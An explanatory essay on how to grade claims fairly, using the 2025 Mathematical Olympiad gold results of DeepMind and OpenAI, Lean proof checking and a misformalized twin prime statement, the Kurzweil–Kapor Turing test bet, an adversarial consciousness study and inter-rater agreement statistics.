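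A better test would have several models grade forecasts that a human panel had already graded, with the forecasters' names removed. Researchers could compare the models' grades with the panel's and check whether a model gives the same grade when asked again. The panel's grades would have to be unpublished, since a model might otherwise have memorized them.

### Two gold medals at the same Olympiad

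The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard. Both systems solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold according to Scientific American.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
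| Graders | The Olympiad's coordinators | Three former medallists organised by OpenAI |
| Criteria | The same as for students | Not the official guidelines, according to critics |
| Who confirmed the score | The Olympiad's president | OpenAI |
| Score | 35 | 35 |

Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president confirming it. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that its three graders worked independently and agreed unanimously on each score. The grading was reportedly blind, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

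OpenAI's procedure was far better than grading its own work in private. It also posted the proofs online, so any mathematician could look for errors. But *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* notes that the company did not disclose how it paid or engaged the graders. Luong was among those who objected that they had not used the official guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. Luong worked on the rival system, but the objection has force because OpenAI had no points to spare. If official graders had a 5% chance of taking a point off each of the five proofs, OpenAI would have kept its gold with a probability of 0.95^5, or about 77%. (The 5% is invented.)

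There is no evidence here that OpenAI's graders were lenient. Grading a mathematical proof leaves less room for leniency than grading a forecast that something will be "common", and anyone can inspect the proof. For a result like this, official grading mainly spares readers from having to settle doubts about the grade themselves.

Even official graders see only the proofs a company hands in, not the attempts it discarded. OpenAI's team had not planned to enter but decided to after promising results in testing, so the public might never have heard about the system if it had done badly.

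### What a machine-checked proof settles

Software can replace the human grader for some mathematical claims. In a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The program checks every step with the same rigor and gives no partial credit, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. It catches mistakes like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts.

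If the checker accepts a proof that adds no assumptions of its own, the formal statement is true. People still have to decide whether that statement means what the author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might formalize it as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4."

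That looks right, since the square of the difference is the same whichever prime is larger. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result can't go below zero, so 11 − 17 is 0. Anyone can therefore choose two primes above N, call the smaller one p, and get (p − q)² = 0. The checker would accept a short, valid proof of a statement unrelated to twin primes.

To check the result, an expert therefore only has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, rather than follow a long proof. An outsider can also write and publish the formal statement before anyone attempts a proof, which is an unusually strict form of pre-specification. People still have to judge whether the theorem is new or important.

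DeepMind's 2024 and 2025 Olympiad systems required different kinds of grading. The 2024 system required translation between ordinary and formal language, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Software could check the formal proofs, but someone had to make sure the translation was faithful. The 2025 system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so human graders had to read every line.

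### Opponents who agree on the test

When no neutral grader is available, two people who disagree can write the test together. Each has a reason to remove wording that would help the other. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as human in conversation. They negotiated detailed rules for the bet.

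The loser of a bet can still claim to have been right. Kurzweil imagines a computer that fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money, but says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", since he thinks Kapor expects a computer to pass centuries later, if ever. If that is their real disagreement, one date is a poor test of it. A second bet on 2050 would have distinguished a prediction that was a few years late from one that was completely wrong. Bettors also need a named judge whom both accept, and a substitute.

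Scientists call the research version of this an adversarial collaboration. In 2025 a large consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays an important role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions before the consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

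The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The back of the brain did not show the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted, and the front mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Researchers still disagreed about how much this weakened either theory, because the two sides had agreed on what to measure but not on how much each would concede if its predictions failed. Opponents can reduce such disagreement by writing down beforehand which claim they will give up after each possible result.

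### Rules for graders

The evidence for the usual rules is uneven, and much of it comes from single cases.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the author grades | Large gap in Kurzweil's case, though the graders used different rules |
| Graders don't know whose prediction it is | OpenAI's Olympiad grading was reportedly blind, but had no unblinded comparison |
| At least two people grade separately and report how often they agree | Low agreement exposes vague wording in both sets of futurists' predictions; effect on accuracy unknown |
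| Graders publish their reasons | Outsiders found questionable grades by Kurzweil and the State of AI Report |
| Anyone can appeal | Readers' objections led Harris to make two changes; no controlled test |

A scorecard can follow the rule about separate graders and still report an agreement rate that means little. Suppose two people each grade 90% of a company's goals as met. If they assigned those grades at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 85% would be barely better than chance, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.17. A scorecard should report kappa or print both sets of grades, and it should show the grades from before the graders discussed them.

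Hiding the forecaster's identity is difficult when the predictions are famous. One solution is to mix them with other people's predictions from the same period. A commenter on Armstrong's project suggested using a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future by "remote viewing", a supposed psychic ability. Graders would be less sure whose prediction they were reading, and McMoneagle's score would provide the baseline needed to judge whether 42% is impressive.

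Appeals can bias grades upward, because a company has staff who will contest every failing grade, while few people bother to contest an undeserved pass. The grader should therefore invite objections to both passing and failing grades for a fixed period, have someone else review disputed grades, and leave the original grade visible beside the new one.
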